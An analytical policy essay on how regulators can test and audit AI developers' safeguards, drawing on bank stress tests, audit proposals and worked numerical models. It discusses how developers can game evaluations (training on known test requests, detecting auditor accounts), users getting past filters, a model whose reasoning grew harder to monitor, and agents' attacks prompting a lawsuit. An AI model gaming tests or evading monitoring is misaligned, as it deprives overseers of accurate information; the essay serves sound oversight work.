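Suppose there are ten kinds of dangerous request, and an institute can afford to test two. Guarding against each kind costs the developer $1 million. If the institute announces the two kinds, the developer guards against those and ignores the other eight. If the institute picks two at random and keeps them secret, each kind the developer leaves unguarded has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. The developer will then guard against all ten if each discovery would cost it more than $5 million, and against none if it would cost less.

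| Loss for each gap found | Cost of each safeguard | Kinds guarded if the test is announced | Kinds guarded if the test is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $1m | 2 | 0 |
| $8m | $1m | 2 | 10 |
| $8m | $2m | 2 | 0 |

The last row could represent a developer with a small safety team, which finds each safeguard harder to build. Lazear reaches the same conclusion about pupils. Those who find learning hard do better when they know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able pupils.

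California can't fine a developer for honestly reporting a bad result, so the loss would have to come from customers, investors or staff. If they hardly react, a secret test could leave a model with fewer safeguards than an announced one. Testing more widely helps, because a loss of $2.5 million per gap would be enough if the institute tested four kinds instead of two.

A regulator can also announce everything it might measure but keep secret how much each measure will count. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service examinations, so that candidates would have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when such secrecy is worthwhile.

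Suppose a developer has 100 months of engineers' time. Each month adds 1 point to its filter score or 0.8 points to its monitoring score, and the regulator doesn't know which is easier for this developer. If both scores count equally, the developer will spend all 100 months on the filter. If the regulator will instead toss a coin after the work is finished to choose which score counts, a developer that worked only on the filter would get either 100 points or nothing. A developer that dislikes risk (say, its satisfaction rises with the square root of its score) does best by spending about 56 months on the filter and 44 on monitoring.

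A developer that doesn't mind risk will still put everything into the filter, because an average of 50 points beats 40. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss is also worse than an open rule if the regulator knows as much as the developer about which task is easier, or has little need for a balance between the two. Even when the coin toss works, the uncertainty burdens the developer. A start-up that needs a good result for its next funding round would probably feel this more than Google would.

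Test requests also usually stop being secret once testers use them, because the developer runs the model and can record its inputs. The institute then needs new, equally hard requests for the next round.

### How American banks got to see their stress test

For years, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept secret part of its test of whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It first ran the test in 2009 and now does so every year. It invents a recession and uses 21 linked models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has helped to set how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test, the bank needs a buffer of 3 percentage points plus an allowance for a year's dividends.

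The Fed publishes each bank's stress test results. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019) reports that this increased confidence, although many analysts had warned before the first test that it would be destabilising. The Fed was much more reluctant to publish the models. It argued that banks could use them to change their results without changing their risks. Banks might also all buy the assets for which the models predicted small losses, or copy the Fed's models and stop looking for risks themselves.

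One commenter cited the precedent of OFHEO, the former supervisor of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. OFHEO had published its full stress-test model, and a historical study found that this made the test ineffective. The Fed settled on a compromise in 2019, releasing some equations, lists of the main variables, and imaginary loan portfolios with the losses its models predicted for them.

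The banks wanted more disclosure, and in December 2024 business groups sued, claiming that the stress test's secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its equations, variables and coefficients, and to take public comments on each year's hypothetical recession before using it. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that disclosure would let outside experts improve the models, help banks plan, and help investors understand the results.

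Michael Barr, formerly the Fed's head of supervision, cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and buy temporary protection that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. He also expected banks to object only to the parts of the models that made them hold more capital, so each round of comments would make the test easier. The Fed couldn't take the models back if publishing them turned out to be a mistake.

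Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection to a related plan to average each bank's results over two years. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive.

In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so it could first consider comments on the stress test models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw this as the stagnation he had warned about. In June all 32 banks passed the test (ABC News, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, 2026), and their combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). This isn't good evidence of gaming, because Barr had already described the proposed recession as mild by past standards, and with buffers frozen, a better result brought no immediate reward.

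The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September, again by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Some unpredictability remains. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the Fed will count the worse one, according to an article on a Chinese financial news site (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). By early December the banking groups had decided to drop their lawsuit (中财网, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, 2026).

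Nobody has yet measured how much banks game the published models. According to Barr, the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. The dispute suggests that a regulator will struggle to keep a test secret once a lot of money depends on the result. Barr would prefer to separate the test from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. That would weaken the legal objection to secrecy, but in Lazear's model it would also weaken the incentive, because a secret test needs a large penalty.

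An AI regulator could publish a test's topics, scoring rules and some sample requests, and keep the real requests private. Developers could then challenge an unfair rule without being able to train on the answers.

### Outside audits

A secret test is of little use if the developer gives the tester a better-protected model than its customers get. An outsider can't catch this from the model's answers alone.

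*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential material, such as training records, how a company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and would examine the security of model weights and the internal use of models as well as public products.

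The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier AI in general. In the biology example, a level 1 auditor might attack the filter but accept the company's word that it covers every customer. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements, so the auditor might check the filter's settings and logs. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

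The case for these audits rests mainly on comparisons with other industries, such as financial accounting and product testing. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with internal access can find flaws, but no one has compared the safeguards of audited and unaudited developers. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits.

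The most familiar objection is that companies usually pay their own auditors. Illinois will forbid developers to tie the fee to the findings, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. If the contract brings in $1 million of profit a year and would otherwise last five years, that could cost the auditor up to $5 million. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that can strip bad auditors of their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

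An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its filter. The proposal would therefore attach conditions to each finding and cancel the finding automatically when its conditions no longer hold, so an audit of a filter might expire as soon as the developer retrains the filter.

### Assessors inside the company

Nursing homes improved their care during inspections and let it decline afterwards. An AI developer would find this harder if the inspector worked in its office. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. They note that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections.

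The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (2026), Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside the laboratories.

Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would disclose whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would then have to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. Without these follow-up requirements, a company could host evaluators for years and fix very little.

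METR's early pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI were small. At OpenAI the evaluators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A permanent team would need many more people with rare skills, and company staff would have to spend time helping them.

On-site evaluators may also come across trade secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work is still safer than sending the same material elsewhere, because the company can supervise evaluators and limit what they take away. But evaluators who spend months with a company's engineers may come to see its problems as the engineers do. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but developers would worry more about their secrets.

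### Results with and without safeguards

Requiring a developer to publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results would stop it from publishing only the post-mitigation result of 3 without the pre-mitigation result of 60. But the two results wouldn't show whether the test was weak.

A third figure, showing how well the protected model withstands expert attack, would help. Suppose outside specialists spend 40 hours attacking it and then get useful help on 30 of the 100 requests. If the other figures are 60 without the filter and 3 with it, a reader can tell that the filter stops casual users but blocks only half of the help a determined attacker could otherwise get. If the specialists get help on only 4 requests, the filter is much stronger.

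Even the pre-mitigation figure depends on how the developer counts results. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 65 if refusals count as successes and 40 if they count as failures.

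Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice when testing how dangerous a model might be. But it also makes the safeguards look more effective when a developer publishes scores with and without them, since a fall from 65 to 3 is more impressive than a fall from 40 to 3. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this, and it disclosed the rule. Testers can mostly avoid the problem by using a version of the model without refusal training.

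There is no direct evidence that publishing both pre- and post-mitigation scores leads developers to build better safeguards. Rivals can also learn how capable a model is from its pre-mitigation scores, so the full figures may belong in a confidential report.

### Listing every change to a framework

Zhu found that most developers explained changes to their safety frameworks too vaguely for a reader to identify each weakened commitment. A regulator could instead require developers to list the old and new wording of each commitment they change, whether the change weakens or strengthens it, and the reason for the change.

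The Fed's proposal contains a useful addition. When it planned to change its stress-test models, it compared the new ones with those behind the 2024 and 2025 tests. Barr could therefore point out that three of the changes would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion. (The Fed expected another change to offset most of this.)

An AI developer could likewise apply new thresholds to its old evaluation results. Suppose it raises its biology threshold from 40 to 65 and describes this as "reflecting improved understanding". If it also has to apply the new threshold to last year's model, which scored 60, it must disclose that the model would no longer need a filter, which is much harder to disguise than a change of wording.

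Lists like this take little work to produce and pose little security risk. But a developer that makes fewer precise promises has fewer changes to report. It might replace "we will test every model before release" with "we will test models as appropriate", report that one embarrassing change, and never have to report another. A rule requiring these lists therefore also needs to set a minimum level of detail for the framework itself. The rule might also discourage sensible changes, because a developer that drops a useless test would have to report it as a weakening.

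### Showing the judgement calls

Lists of changes to a framework don't cover decisions that were never in it, such as how to count refusals or when to stop looking for jailbreaks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of scorers showed that these decisions can matter as much as the test.

Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a standard list of the points where a developer has to make such a choice, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each developer would record what it chose at each point and why. The office could then identify and question developers whose choices were unusual, but it wouldn't dictate what they chose. At present, developers largely decide which of their choices to mention.

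In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behavior. More testing alone can't settle whether that was acceptable, because someone has to decide how much monitoring the public can do without. A standard list would require every developer to answer the same question.

No regulator has tried this, so there is no evidence on how developers would respond. Their lawyers might write the same legally safe paragraph under every heading. Prat's model also suggests that if four developers count refusals as successes and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may change its method to avoid looking odd, even if it had a good reason for its original method. The AI Office could reduce this pressure by collecting the answers in confidence and publishing only the range.

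### Incidents and performance in use

A safeguard can pass its tests and still fail in use, for example because alerts arrive faster than staff can read them. Developers could report incidents and everyday performance alongside test scores, such as how often they find serious misuse, how long they take to stop it, and what share of alerts a person reviews.

SB 53 requires some incident reports, but that requirement didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends increasing the number of people who can evaluate developers' claims and preparing for AI systems that automate AI research.

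However, as with OpenAI's published cases, a developer that monitors more closely will have more to report. Suppose developer A has 40 serious cases of misuse a year and detects half of them, while developer B has 100 and detects a tenth. A reports 20 cases and B reports 10, so B looks twice as safe. B could reduce its count further by monitoring less.

An outside institute could correct for this by planting harmless imitations of misuse. If A detects 10 of 20 planted cases and B detects 2 of 20, the institute can estimate that A had 20 / 0.5 = 40 real cases and B had 10 / 0.1 = 100. A developer then gains nothing by not looking for misuse. But with only 20 planted cases, B's true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 800, so the institute would need to plant a couple of hundred. The developer would also have to be unable to tell the planted cases from real misuse.

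After California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, developers may also want some legal protection before they report more than they must.

### Smaller developers and ageing rules

A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. If every developer had to pay for an audit, some small companies might leave the market, and the developers that remained would face less competition. Exempting small companies isn't a complete answer, because their models may be just as dangerous as those of large companies.

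Bank regulators deal with this partly by varying how often they test. The Fed tests the largest banks every year, but generally tests those in its lowest category every other year. Brundage and colleagues instead match the depth of the audit to how advanced the developer is. Of the measures here, a list of framework changes is probably the easiest for a small company to afford, and resident evaluators the hardest.

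Detailed rules also go out of date, because a required test may miss dangers that appear a year later while developers keep preparing for it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, notes that lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that it may go out of date. California's legislature can amend the law fairly easily, but Congress can take years even when it agrees on a change. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and what they must report.

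That makes the law faster to change, but the agency can still be slow. The Fed can revise its own models, yet it kept banks' old capital buffers for another year after deciding to consult the public on those models. An AI regulator that consulted developers before each new test could easily fall a generation of AI models behind.

### One developer under two regimes

Suppose determined users still get past a developer's filter with 30 of 100 new biology requests, but the developer's own test, which uses familiar requests and little effort, gives a score of 3 rather than 30. If people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, the filter lets 300 through. Account monitoring stops a fifth of those in time, leaving 240 harmful cases.

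The developer can do any of the following:

- For $0.5 million, it can train the model on the familiar requests. The known-test score falls from 3 to 1, but nothing changes for new requests.
- For $2 million, it can build a better filter. Determined users then succeed with 10 of 100 new requests, and the known-test score also falls to 1.
- For $1 million, it can improve its monitoring, which then stops three-fifths of the people who get past the filter. No test score changes.

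Customers and investors reward the developer with $0.3 million for each point its published score falls.

If the law requires only a published score on the known test, training on the familiar requests costs the developer $0.5 million and earns $0.6 million. The better filter earns the same amount but costs $2 million, and better monitoring earns nothing. The developer therefore trains on the familiar requests and publishes a score of 1.

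Now suppose an auditor attacks the model with unseen requests and publishes the result, along with an estimate of the number of harmful cases based on planted ones. Observers also pay the developer $50,000 for each case it prevents. Training on the familiar requests no longer earns the developer anything. The better filter lowers the audited score by 20 points, which alone earns $6 million, and it also cuts harmful cases from 240 to 80. Better monitoring then prevents another 40 cases, worth $2 million, so the developer adopts both the filter and the monitoring.

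| | Published score, known test | Audited result, unseen test, incident data |
|---|---|---|
| Work the developer does | Trains on familiar requests | Better filter and monitoring |
| Spending on that work | $0.5m | $3m |
| Published score | 3, then 1 | 30, then 10 |
| Harmful cases a year | 240, then 240 | 240, then 40 |

An audited developer can still look better without being safer. It could try to recognise the auditor's accounts and apply stricter safeguards to them, or argue that borderline cases don't count as incidents. It might also block nearly all biology questions, so the auditor should count the harmless requests the model refuses.

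The result also depends on how much observers care. If each point were worth only $50,000 and each prevented case $5,000, the better filter would earn $1.8 million but cost $2 million, and monitoring would also lose money. The developer would do nothing under either regime. A hospital would at least see a score of 30 instead of 3 and could decide not to buy.

In the main example, the safer model has the worse published score, 10 against 1. A developer that volunteered for the audit while its rivals kept publishing scores from known tests could lose customers to them, so this harder test is likely to work best if every frontier developer has to take it.
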